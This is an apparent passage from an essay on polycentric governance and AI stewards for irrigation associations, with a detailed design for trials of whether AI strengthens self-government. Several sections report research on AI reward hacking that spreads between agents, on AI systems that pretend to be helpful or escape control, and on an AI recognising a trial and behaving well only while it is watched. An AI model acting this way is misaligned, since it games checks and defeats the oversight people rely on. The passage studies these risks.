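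Adding another principle about good management cannot answer this objection. McGinnis accepts that groups able to exploit others will do so, and that their victims may find it much harder to organise. His ideal extends the right to organise to anyone a group's actions might harm. People who are already losing need a practical way to use that right, and the usual candidates are exit, voice and rights that an outside body enforces.

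Exit appeals most to liberals and libertarians. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, describes their ideal as an order that gives individuals the greatest possible opportunity to create, join and leave political communities. But a farmer who leaves a canal also leaves his land, and a woman who leaves her village may lose her home and her children. Exit also does not help people the group will not admit. An AI can tell a member what she could take with her, where she might go and what legal help is available, preferably through a channel that her family and the group's officers cannot read.

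Exercising voice can also harm the people who do it. In Peru, some women who asserted their right to take part in male-dominated official irrigation bodies suffered some damage to their reputations. Having several institutions to appeal to doesn't always help either. On the Usangu plains in Tanzania, one researcher found less conflict over irrigation than she had expected, and thought that overlapping institutions gave some people room for practical compromises. Another found that customary and state arrangements together doubly disadvantaged herders, poor women and fishers. Cleaver's team found that herders could choose the institutions that suited them and adapt others, but this could not overcome state policies and economic trends that restricted their way of life.

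Rights imposed from outside did more against the covenants, though slowly. In 1948 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that courts could not enforce them. The ruling did not dissolve the neighbourhood associations, and owners could still follow the covenants voluntarily. Congress did not ban discrimination in most housing sales and rentals until 1968. An AI that refused to enforce such an exclusion, as the floor of rights requires, would likewise remove one of the things sustaining the injustice but leave others in place.

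The warning signs include complaints that people withdraw after a private visit, and women who describe a rule differently when their relatives are absent. The AI should not report a case without the victim's consent unless someone's life is in danger, since exposure may put her at greater risk. It should refuse only the harmful task. If a village depends on the AI for its water and the AI threatens to stop all its work until the elders change their rules, it is governing the village, and carrying out the threat would leave the victims without water too.

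This restraint leaves the AI partly complicit. It helps an unjust group prosper by keeping the canal running, and greater wealth may make it easier for the group to oppress others. The AI's supplier can reduce this problem by checking before installation whether women, minorities and neighbouring groups have anywhere to take their complaints. If not, the supplier could offer forecasts and water-quality warnings to everyone but withhold the monitoring and enforcement tools, which are the most likely to help the powerful and probably the ones the group's leaders would want most.

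### What defenders of polycentric systems can answer

Central governments share most of these faults. Morrison and colleagues take it as obvious that power is uneven under every form of governance. In the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration recommended racial covenants to protect the value of the mortgages it insured, so a national body helped to spread an injustice that other national bodies later fought. Having many centres limits how far an abuse spreads. A few people who capture a ministry can damage every canal in the country, rather than just the one canal that a local association runs. But having many centres can also protect an abuse where it has taken hold, whereas a single national law can help the victims in thousands of neighbourhoods that would never have reformed themselves.

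McGinnis offers a different defence, suggesting that reformers look for "missing institutions" just as economists look for a missing market that would correct a badly working one. In his example of industrial pollution in the United States, some states had attracted factories by relaxing their environmental rules, until national regulation set a minimum. Campaigners then shamed polluting companies, consumers changed what they bought, and firms began competing to look greener, though no single body had planned the whole improvement.

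Blaming a polycentric system's failure on a missing institution is a good way to look for repairs but a weak defence of the system, because someone can say the same after any failure. To make the claim testable, its proponents have to name the missing institution in advance and predict what adding it will change. An AI that proposes a new river committee should do the same, and should suggest a date for closing the committee if the prediction fails.

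Aligica defends federal systems as a way to detect, contain and correct errors. He adds that people who disagree about what is good may still agree on what they must not tolerate, which partly addresses the lack of normative clarity. In Flint, for example, parents could object to lead in the water without sharing a philosophy. Independent critics there detected the error and helped correct it, but only after children had drunk the water for 18 months. Learning whether polycentric systems usually correct themselves sooner than central ones requires studying change over time, and Baldwin and colleagues found the research weakest on that subject.

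Manor argues that this defence also faces a conflict between two things supporters value in polycentric systems, people's freedom to live as they choose and everyone's chance to learn from the resulting experiments. An experiment is informative only if someone controls enough of the conditions to tell what caused the result, which requires planning that restricts people's freedom. The AIs of several associations could keep comparable records and let villages volunteer to try new rules, which would allow some learning while restricting freedom very little. If the AIs instead assigned rules to villages to find out which worked best, they would learn much more but would be governing the villages.

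## Whether local AI systems would stay limited under competition

An AI that leaves villages to govern themselves will exist alongside AI systems that don't. Tang's local stewards would have spending caps, end dates and a ban on extending their own reach, and each of these limits puts them at a disadvantage. plex, an AI safety researcher who discussed the design with Tang in 2025, expects systems that accept such disadvantages to lose to systems that don't, and people to lose as a result.

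### Why plex expects the limits to fail

plex expects any fairly powerful AI with some control over its own development to move towards clearer thinking and wider influence, because these help with almost any task. For example, an AI canal steward could deliver water more reliably if it had more sensors, a larger budget and no end date. plex calls boundedness "an unstable property" and worries that some group will overlook this problem and lose control of what it builds.

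Competition could remove the limits even if no AI sought influence. Investors and governments give more money and authority to whatever wins, and a system that uses no resources on the people around it has more left for winning. Tang and plex discussed this using Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vast AIs called Minds look after the humans aboard their ships. If the Minds competed for power, plex argued, those that used fewer resources on humans would gradually overtake the others. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious people would not help much, because each Mind would comply with as few resources as it could. Tang compared this to a duty to keep a garden, which someone could cheat on by using plastic plants.

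Measurements have the same weakness. Tang suggested public dashboards showing how AI was affecting each community, including how fast it was polarising people, so that nobody could profit from hiding the harm. plex thought the dashboards would help until an AI became capable enough to improve the numbers without improving anyone's life. Tang replied that moral questions are fairly easy to settle within one community, and that wider bodies can handle the rest, as in Ostrom's nested institutions. But every community could be content with its own AI while the whole system moved towards something none of them wanted, and the wider bodies would also be relying on measurements to notice this.

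### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose two blocs start at the same size. The lean bloc grows by 10 percent per period, and the generous bloc grows by 8 percent because it spends part of its income supporting its community. The ratio of the lean bloc's size to the generous bloc's then grows by about 1.85 percent per period (1.10/1.08 ≈ 1.0185).

| Periods | Lean bloc's share | Generous bloc's share |
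|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 86% | 14% |
| 250 | 99% | 1% |

The generous bloc still grows, reaching about 47 times its original size after 50 periods. But its share of the total falls, which matters if both blocs need the same land, electricity or computer chips, because the lean bloc can outbid it. If a period is a year, people have centuries to respond, but plex thinks the process might take only a few years because AI systems could go through many rounds of competition in quick succession. If a period is a week, 250 periods take less than five years.

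A rule that cuts the lean bloc's growth by two points would stop the drift, because both blocs would then grow at 8 percent. But someone has to enforce the rule, and if the lean bloc escapes the penalty half the time, it still holds about 91 percent of the total after 250 periods. Exempting even one small bloc is also dangerous. If nine of ten equal blocs obey the rule and one does not, the exempt bloc becomes larger than the other nine combined after about 120 periods.

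The example also assumes that supporting people only slows growth. If it added more than two points of growth, perhaps because healthy and trusting workers report faults early, the generous bloc would win. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when AI systems that help people could outgrow those that don't. In the model, helpful systems gain an advantage only if people reward them in particular. If they make people richer and every AI benefits from that wealth, the unhelpful systems gain just as much without helping.

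In the model, copies of an AI share software and equipment, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. People can then choose to restore the systems that have helped them. If such failures occur in 5 percent of periods and helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, an AI does best by spending half its activity on helping. This assumes that people restore only helpful systems and that no AI can restore itself. If an AI could restore itself half as well as people can, the same formula gives a best share of only 2.5 percent.

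Lo and Zhao present such results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Still, the results give canal members a good reason to hold the backups, passwords and power supply that their AI needs to restart. A vote at the end of each season on whether to renew the AI would then reward good service. But judging that service takes work, and Lo and Zhao expect people to leave such work to others when everyone shares the benefit.

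### Tang's replies and the Montreal Protocol

Tang hoped to change what people find profitable. If everyone knew that limited, controllable systems gave better returns, building unlimited ones would seem irresponsible and would lose investment. plex thought the system with fewer limits would earn more, since many people would happily tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company. plex added that it is much easier to hide how far a system has drifted from its limits than to detect it.

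Tang's main precedent was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out Freon and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. plex objected that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements and gave up little. Tang replied that governments set the deadline before the alternatives were commercially viable, which pushed companies to develop them. This supports Tang's view that a rule can come before the technology that makes it practical to follow. But refrigerants were worth far less to their makers than advanced AI is, and plex knew of no technology of comparable economic and strategic importance that the world had held back. Breaches of the treaty are also easier to detect than an AI exceeding its limits, because the banned chemicals show up in air samples. When emissions of one of them rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase and traced much of it to eastern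 China.

Tang also thought that stopping rogue developers would be almost trivial in a world where defence had the advantage. Tang expected that until then, well-defended communities would establish the norm of limited AI, and larger players would impose it on everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses the name d/acc for efforts to speed up technologies that protect people and distribute power. *d/acc* (2025) contrasts these with technologies that make it easier to cause harm or that concentrate power in an elite. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the related objection that, in a well-known takeover scenario, the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's economies and defences barely improve.

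The criticism is fair, but better defence does not stop the rival bloc from outgrowing the generous one. Suppose the generous bloc is safe until its rival is ten times its size. At the growth rates above, that takes about 125 periods. If better defence raises the threshold to 100 times its size, the generous bloc is safe for about 250 periods. A tenfold improvement in defence therefore only doubles the time, though people could use that time to agree on a rule.

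Tang's last reply was that a well-coordinated society would decide together not to build more powerful AI if it found that it could not do so safely. To keep the public's support until then, Tang would present the programme as a way to reduce polarisation and solve other present problems. Public support is hard to win for a safety measure whose only success is that nothing happens, as it would have been for reinforced cockpit doors before the attacks of September 2001.

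plex agreed that a society able to notice the danger and stop would have succeeded, or at least be much better off than today's. They also agreed that nobody is ready to build superintelligence, that people should practise on existing systems such as recommendation algorithms, and that some stable arrangement at the top must prevent the worst outcomes while leaving people free beneath it. But plex still expects safety to require a theory of alignment that holds however capable an AI becomes, and expects people to need it before they build powerful AI agents. In plex's view, Tang's methods could make it more likely that people find such a theory or avoid the need for one.

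### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, the same could happen in every state. *Liberty by Design* applies this reasoning to military force, arguing that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, but a fully automated army would leave the decision to its commander.

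Irrigation associations also depend on their members needing each other. The nine societies on the Bacarra-Vintar River rebuild their shared dam by hand after floods, so the largest have a reason to keep the smallest involved. If machines rebuilt the dam, that reason would disappear. Ostrom's principle that benefits should match contributions would also be much less applicable, because nobody would be contributing labour. An association should therefore agree, before it automates its upkeep, that a member's vote and basic share of water do not depend on work. At that stage, farmers can still refuse to clear the channel if others break the agreement.

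Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its user is not enough. Every system could do its own task correctly while the economy as a whole stopped serving people. Anyone who held back would lose to competitors who did not. They expect legal limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. Some remedies also create new dependence. If the state supports people who have lost their income to AI, for example, it gains economic power over them when they no longer have any over it.

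Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and technology has seldom developed without such conflict. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But strikes and tax revolts work because somebody needs the strikers' labour or the taxpayers' money, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, while that is still true. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. They propose, among other things, faster and more representative democratic processes, which an AI that supports institutions could help provide.

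### Monitors who cannot understand what they monitor

Ostrom's principles depend on another kind of rough equality. People in her successful groups could understand one another's actions. A guard at Castellón knew what an illegally opened gate looked like, and an Alanya fisher could see who had taken his site. The players in her laboratory games all had the same number of tokens and the same choices. This equality makes monitoring easy, because anyone who could break a rule can also recognise when someone else does. It also makes small penalties effective, because the offender will need the others' cooperation again.

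Suppose instead that one farmer has an AI that can predict the guard's route, alter the gauge readings and write an appeal that no panel can rebut. Monitoring, penalties and dispute resolution would all fail together, even though the rules had not changed.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government generally assume a rough equality of understanding, and that nobody noticed this assumption because it had always held. A central bank, for example, is an expert body that legislators hold accountable by reading its published minutes, questioning its officials and replacing its leaders. If the minutes are vague, the other two checks still work. But if the expert is an AI far beyond human understanding, all three weaken together, because each depends on somebody being able to judge how well the AI is doing.

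Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. For example, courts in Wisconsin use a sentencing tool whose developer keeps its method secret, but the method is a simple statistical model that experts could check if they had access. Access would not help them check an AI whose decisions depended on reasoning no human could follow.

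People can also agree to loosen the limits on an AI's task. Rost describes three ways this happens, all of which could occur in a canal association. Members pleased with the AI's water schedule might vote to let it manage the accounts, and later hire the guards. It might exceed its authority during a flood and do so well that the meeting approves afterwards. Or it might point out, correctly, that decisions about water depend on decisions about crops, which in turn depend on decisions about loans. Every expansion would satisfy Tang's requirement for democratic authority, yet after ten years the association might have few decisions left to make. Members could counter this by setting a fixed list of decisions the AI may never take over, and by making every new task expire unless they renew it.

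Rost analyses a single superintelligent authority, and notes that several systems checking one another might do better. A canal's AI would have a much smaller task, and members can often judge its results without understanding its reasoning, since anybody can see whether water reached the last field. Members would have far more trouble judging a forecast of the aquifer thirty years ahead, or noticing that the AI had helped choose the measures they use to judge it.

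### Why the target still needs a reliable AI

Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, because otherwise the rules governing it would not matter. An AI that is supposed to strengthen institutions depends on the same assumption. If its developers train it on how satisfied members say they are, it might learn to flatter them instead of informing them. Choosing self-government as the target does not solve the technical problem of making an AI pursue its target. It does make some failures less harmful, because an AI with a small budget can do less damage and members can replace it, but only if the AI respects its budget and allows itself to be replaced.

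The limits also have to survive upgrades. plex worries that developers who use one model to build the next may accidentally remove part of what made the earlier one safe. If each upgrade has a 95 percent chance of preserving the limits, and these chances are independent, the limits have about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 upgrades.

Heavier penalties do not necessarily make AI systems more reliable. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI under human control. Openly selfish systems lose growth when evaluators identify them. Helpful systems give up 10 percent of their growth to serve people. Other selfish systems give up 15 percent to appear helpful or 20 percent to escape control. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the helpful systems and 10 percent of the openly selfish ones, but never catch those that pretend or escape. The table shows each kind's growth in a period, where 1 is the growth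 of a selfish system that nobody penalises.

| Growth lost when evaluators judge a system selfish | Selfish | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Selfish systems do better below that range, and above it helpful systems lose so much from mistaken penalties that pretending to help works better. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, the upper limit would disappear. Improving the evaluation is therefore safer than raising the penalty, though this would not help if pretending took fewer resources than helping.

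Control also has to last. Suppose helping reduces an AI's growth by 5 percent per training cycle, and people stop both penalising selfish systems and rewarding helpful ones. After 50 cycles, which might take about 25 years, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing each village's AI separately could miss a failure that appears only when the AIs work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect test. Honest agents either submitted a correct solution, which failed that test, or reported that the test was wrong. Others violated their instructions and cheated by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running the same OpenAI model.

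When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. The models and the rule were the same in both cases. When agents had no example to copy but were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who were not told this.

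An AI reviewer rejected almost all of the cheats but left them in the record, and 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. On Ostrom's canals, a small public fine reassures honest farmers that others are obeying the rules, but a rejected cheat can also show an AI agent how to cheat. If farmers use AI agents, the association should therefore publish that it caught a breach without describing the method in enough detail for the agents to copy it. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

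In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. Three rounds after the first exposure, 12 percent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30 percent where honest agents stayed silent. In a separate team experiment, 20 percent cheated after a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it. A river board should therefore let neighbouring canals' AIs and members challenge a report before accepting it.

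The results give some support for setting end dates for local AI. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new steward each season might therefore stop some bad habits from carrying over, as long as the notes it inherits do not preserve them.

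Cheating was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Agents that manage water might behave differently, but their developers should test them in groups before assuming so.

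### Many villages and few developers

A thousand villages could each have their own AI and still depend on one company. Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by a handful of large corporations. A village can write rules for its AI, but the developer of the underlying model can change how the AI interprets them. If one update can change the AIs that manage a thousand villages' canals, the villages' decisions are less independent than they appear.

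Sharing a model also makes AI systems more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each canal's AI has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If a thousand canals use independent models, about ten fail in a typical year and the other canals can help. If they all use the same model and its failures affect every copy, all thousand fail together about once in a century. The average number of failures is the same, but when they fail together, no canal has a working system to lend. An association can protect itself by checking its model with one from a different developer, keeping its records in a format other software can read, and practising without AI. A model that members can download and run themselves would keep working if its developer withdrew support, though every copy would still have the same flaws.

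The strongest case against central control of AI is that concentrated power is the greater danger. *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, an essay by Ramez Naam, compares a world under one extremely powerful AI with a world in which almost everyone has access to many. It argues that those who want a single system should have to prove their case, because some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in too few hands, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader replied that variety is not good in itself, since a diversity of nuclear and biological weapons would not make the world safer.

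The historical evidence is weaker than it seems, because the plural societies that did well consisted of people with roughly equal abilities. But automation also makes concentrated power more dangerous. Past tyrants needed soldiers and workers who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with automated forces would not. Any body strong enough to impose the two-point growth penalty on every bloc could become such a ruler, especially if it used AI to enforce the rule. It would be safer to have many independent bodies look for violations and to require several to agree before imposing a penalty. But that would slow enforcement, which might then come too late in plex's fastest scenario.

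## Testing whether an AI strengthens an institution

An irrigation association that installs an AI needs to know whether its members govern themselves better or worse as a result. A competent manager who took over the canal could produce a good harvest and satisfied members, so "strengthen" needs a definition that an AI can fail to meet even when it achieves both.

A workable definition of a strong institution has four conditions: members still make and change the rules, the resource stays in good condition, people who lose a vote or a dispute still accept the process, and the group can manage without the AI. Before the trial, the members and an outside auditor choose a measure for each condition and set its minimum acceptable level. The AI has strengthened the institution if at least one measure ends up better than in similar groups without AI and none falls below its minimum. It has weakened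 the institution if at least one measure falls below its minimum and none improves. If some measures improve and others fall below their minimums, the result is mixed.

The auditor should not average the results into one score, because a large harvest could then offset poorly attended meetings. Whoever chose the weights would also be deciding how much self-government to trade for grain.

### Measures and ways to game them

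Each measure needs a second one as a check, because the supplier, the chairman or the AI may learn to improve the figure without improving anything else.

| Condition | Main measure | How someone could game it | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members make and change rules | Ordinary members' proposals that reach a vote each year | The chairman or the AI writes trivial proposals for members to sign | Whether randomly chosen members can explain a recent rule and how to reverse it |
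| The resource holds up | Water reaching the last fields | Officers send extra water on inspection days, or farmers pump from unmeasured wells | Unannounced readings at random points, including wells |
| Losers accept the process | Share of losers who would accept the same procedure again | Officers steer the interviewer towards friendly losers | Whether losers still attend, pay and help with repairs |
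| The group copes without the AI | Days to agree on a new schedule in a shortage drill | Members store schedules the AI wrote earlier, or consult another AI by phone | A new problem that the auditor invents that day and watches them solve |

Tang recommends always measuring "trust-under-loss", which is whether people trust a system after it has gone against them. A survey alone may not distinguish trust from resignation or fear. Attendance can also mislead, since a farmer who can't leave the canal may keep going to meetings he despises. The auditor should also interview some of the people who lost in private, including any who have left.

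How people make a real decision is harder to fake than their answers to a survey. *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) describes how field teams told villages in Sierra Leone about a competition for $2,500 grants. The teams asked each village to choose five people to lead its application, then stood aside and recorded how the discussion went, including whether women and young people took part. An auditor could give an irrigation association a similar decision to make and observe who speaks.

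Members can write some of the tests themselves. Tang describes Weval, a "Wikipedia for Evals" where communities record the harms and unexpected benefits they have experienced with AI, so developers can test their models against them. Farmers could contribute a question in their own dialect about water turns, with the answer their guard would give. Tests like this can show whether a model understands a community, but a model could pass them all while attendance at the association's meetings collapsed. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, so the association should keep some private.

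### Running the trial

To set a baseline, the auditor records every measure for a full year before the AI has any influence. A single season is too short because a wet spring can make any schedule look fair.

The AI is then introduced in stages. At first it runs in shadow mode, producing schedules that nobody follows, so the auditor can compare them with what the members decide. Next it assists on one branch of the canal, where a mistake would do limited damage, and only then on the whole canal.

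Comparison groups show what would have happened without the AI. The researchers choose at random which associations receive the AI, so that drought and grain prices affect the groups alike. Some associations continue as before, and others receive a human clerk who costs the same as the AI, because an AI could easily do better than no help and still be a worse purchase than a clerk. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) recommends a similar pair of comparisons for fact-checking tools, one with people who practise without AI and one with people who get no extra practice.

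After two years, half of the associations with AI, chosen at random, lose it for a year. Members consent to this at the start but don't learn in advance which associations will lose it. The flood alarm stays on so that nobody loses a crop because of the test. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a similar design for people, such as doctors, who make repeated decisions. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. They define the "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who have just lost the algorithm and people who never had it. Such tests are still uncommon. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

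An auditor paid by neither the supplier nor the chairman checks the instruments throughout the trial, and publishes the floors and the planned analysis before any results arrive. The auditor can also plant known errors in copies of the water accounts and see whether members find them. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that such tests must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If one association's members find 6 of 10 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, so the auditor has to pool results from many associations.

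Everyone should agree in advance on when to stop the trial. It ends at once in any association where the AI exceeds its authority, someone loses drinking water because of the AI, or the supplier withholds records. It pauses if the last fields receive less than half their share for two weeks. Members can also vote to end it at any time without giving a reason. Even after a record harvest, the trial should run its full length before anyone decides whether to install the AI everywhere, because lost skill may show only in the year without the AI.

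### How many associations a trial needs

Suppose the main outcome is a household survey score, and the researchers want to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between households. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that large if it is real, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. Each arm of the trial then needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2², or about 392, households.

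That figure assumes that households are independent, but neighbours share a canal, a chairman and the weather. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of households per association, and ICC, the within-group correlation, measures how alike households in the same association are. With 20 households per association and an ICC of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each arm needs about 1,137 households, or 57 associations.

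The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* notes that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, a range that makes a large difference to the cost:

| Households per association | Correlation | Households per arm | Associations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 765 | 39 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,137 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1,882 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4,273 | 43 |

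Interviewing five times as many households in each association reduces the number of associations needed by only 14, because the extra neighbours add little new information. The full trial has four arms (no help, a clerk, AI throughout, and AI that is later withdrawn), so at 57 associations per arm it needs 228.

Even 57 associations per arm are too few for some of the most important measures. Each association provides only one figure for attendance and one for proposals that reach a vote, so interviewing more households does not help. A trial of this size can reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.52 standard deviations in these figures. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations would take 392 associations per arm, or about 200 if the baseline and later figures had a correlation of 0.7. A smaller trial can still reveal serious damage, but researchers should not report a failure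 to detect harm as proof that there was none.

The real effect may also be much smaller than 0.2. Casey and colleagues followed 236 communities in Sierra Leone. A government programme had given half of them about $5,000 each in grants and six months of help with running inclusive village committees. Eleven years after the programme began, these communities were 0.204 standard deviations ahead of the others on infrastructure and economic activity, but only 0.062 ahead on institutions. If an AI changed the household score by 0.062, detecting the effect would require about 590 associations in each arm. Policymakers in Sierra Leone had predicted institutional gains of around 0.25, so predictions by officials who know a programme are a poor substitute for a comparison group.

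### What happens to skill when AI help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the next three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. In a second experiment that corrected this problem, the gap was smaller, at 71 percent against 77. The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

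Other experiments are less worrying. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no evidence of harm after participants lost their assistant, and a modest benefit for those with less education. However, the follow-up questions were about the task they had just completed with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later correctly solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They may have asked for help because they found the puzzles harder. More usefully, the study found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would do alone. An association that skipped the withdrawal year would make the same overestimate.

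The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the main objections, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

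A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after did not differ significantly. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. But the trial had no group that never used AI, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

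These studies suggest that skill loss is possible but not inevitable, and that it depends partly on whether people let the AI do their thinking. None of them tested a self-governing group. If an association's experienced members retire and their successors have never run a drought meeting without AI, the association could lose its skills even though no individual member has lost any.

Better AI could make the loss worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for staff practice only when it seems worth the cost. With their weakest automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75 percent when it first fails. With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice and catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 percent when it fails. These figures come from a calculation with assumed costs, but they are a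 reason for an association to repeat the withdrawal test after a major upgrade.

Some professions already require practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a cancer doctor describes making at least one radiotherapy plan a week without AI as "sharpening the blade". An association could run one watering rotation each season without AI, and should record that it did. Gan and Gan report that after the US aviation regulator encouraged pilots to fly manually more often, an audit found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often they did so.

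### Scoring one association

An invented association with 100 members uses an AI for two years, then goes a year without it. The last column gives the average for similar associations that never had AI, whose figures hardly changed over the period.

| Measure | Before | With AI | After withdrawal | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (tonnes per hectare) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Farmers' turns that follow the schedule | 82% | 94% | 83% | 83% |
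| Members at an average meeting | 62 | 41 | 45 | 60 |
| Rule changes that members propose and vote on each year | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Losers who would accept the procedure again | 70% | 71% | 66% | 69% |
| Days to agree in a shortage drill | 9 | 3 | 21 | 10 |

The members had set minimums of 50 people at a meeting, three rule changes a year and 60 percent acceptance of the process among losers, and a maximum of 14 days for the drill without AI. With the AI, the harvest and compliance with the schedule clearly improved, and losers still accepted the process. But attendance and rule changes fell below their minimums and the drill took more than 14 days, so the verdict is mixed.

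In the drill, members took 21 days to agree on a new schedule, while their neighbours took 10. This makes it less likely that the meetings were empty merely because members had less to complain about, since contented members should have been able to agree about as quickly as their neighbours.

The drill also separates two effects of removing the AI. Agreement took 18 days longer than it had with the AI. Seven of those days (10 − 3) reflect the loss of a useful tool, since they are the difference between having the AI and never having had it. The other 11 (21 − 10) suggest that the association had become less capable than it would have been without the AI, though with only one association, part of that gap could be chance.

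Members could still keep the AI after a mixed verdict, since an extra half-tonne per hectare may matter more to a poor family than a well-attended meeting. Or they could keep its forecasts and gauges, go back to drafting their own schedules, and score themselves again a year later. But the supplier could not truthfully advertise that its AI had strengthened the association.

### What no local trial can show about more capable AI

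Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, and a far more capable successor would be a different system that needed its own trial. Even for the same system, a trial without disasters would be weak evidence about rare ones. The two AI arms would provide a combined 285 years of experience (57 associations for three years and 57 for two). If no disaster occurred, the true rate could still be about 1 percent per association per year, or ten disasters a year among a thousand canals. If every association used the same model, their failures would not be independent and the trial would rule out even less.

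A more capable AI might also recognise the trial and behave well until it ended. It could persuade losers that they had a fair hearing, which would make the measure of acceptance unreliable, and it could make mistakes that neither the members nor the auditor knew enough to notice. The withdrawal year would show only that people can remove a system that lets them, not that they could remove one that controlled their bank, their electricity and the ministry that regulates them.

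Finally, a trial compares associations with AI to associations without it, so it can't detect a change that weakens both. For example, a government might lose interest in farmers whose labour and taxes it no longer needs.
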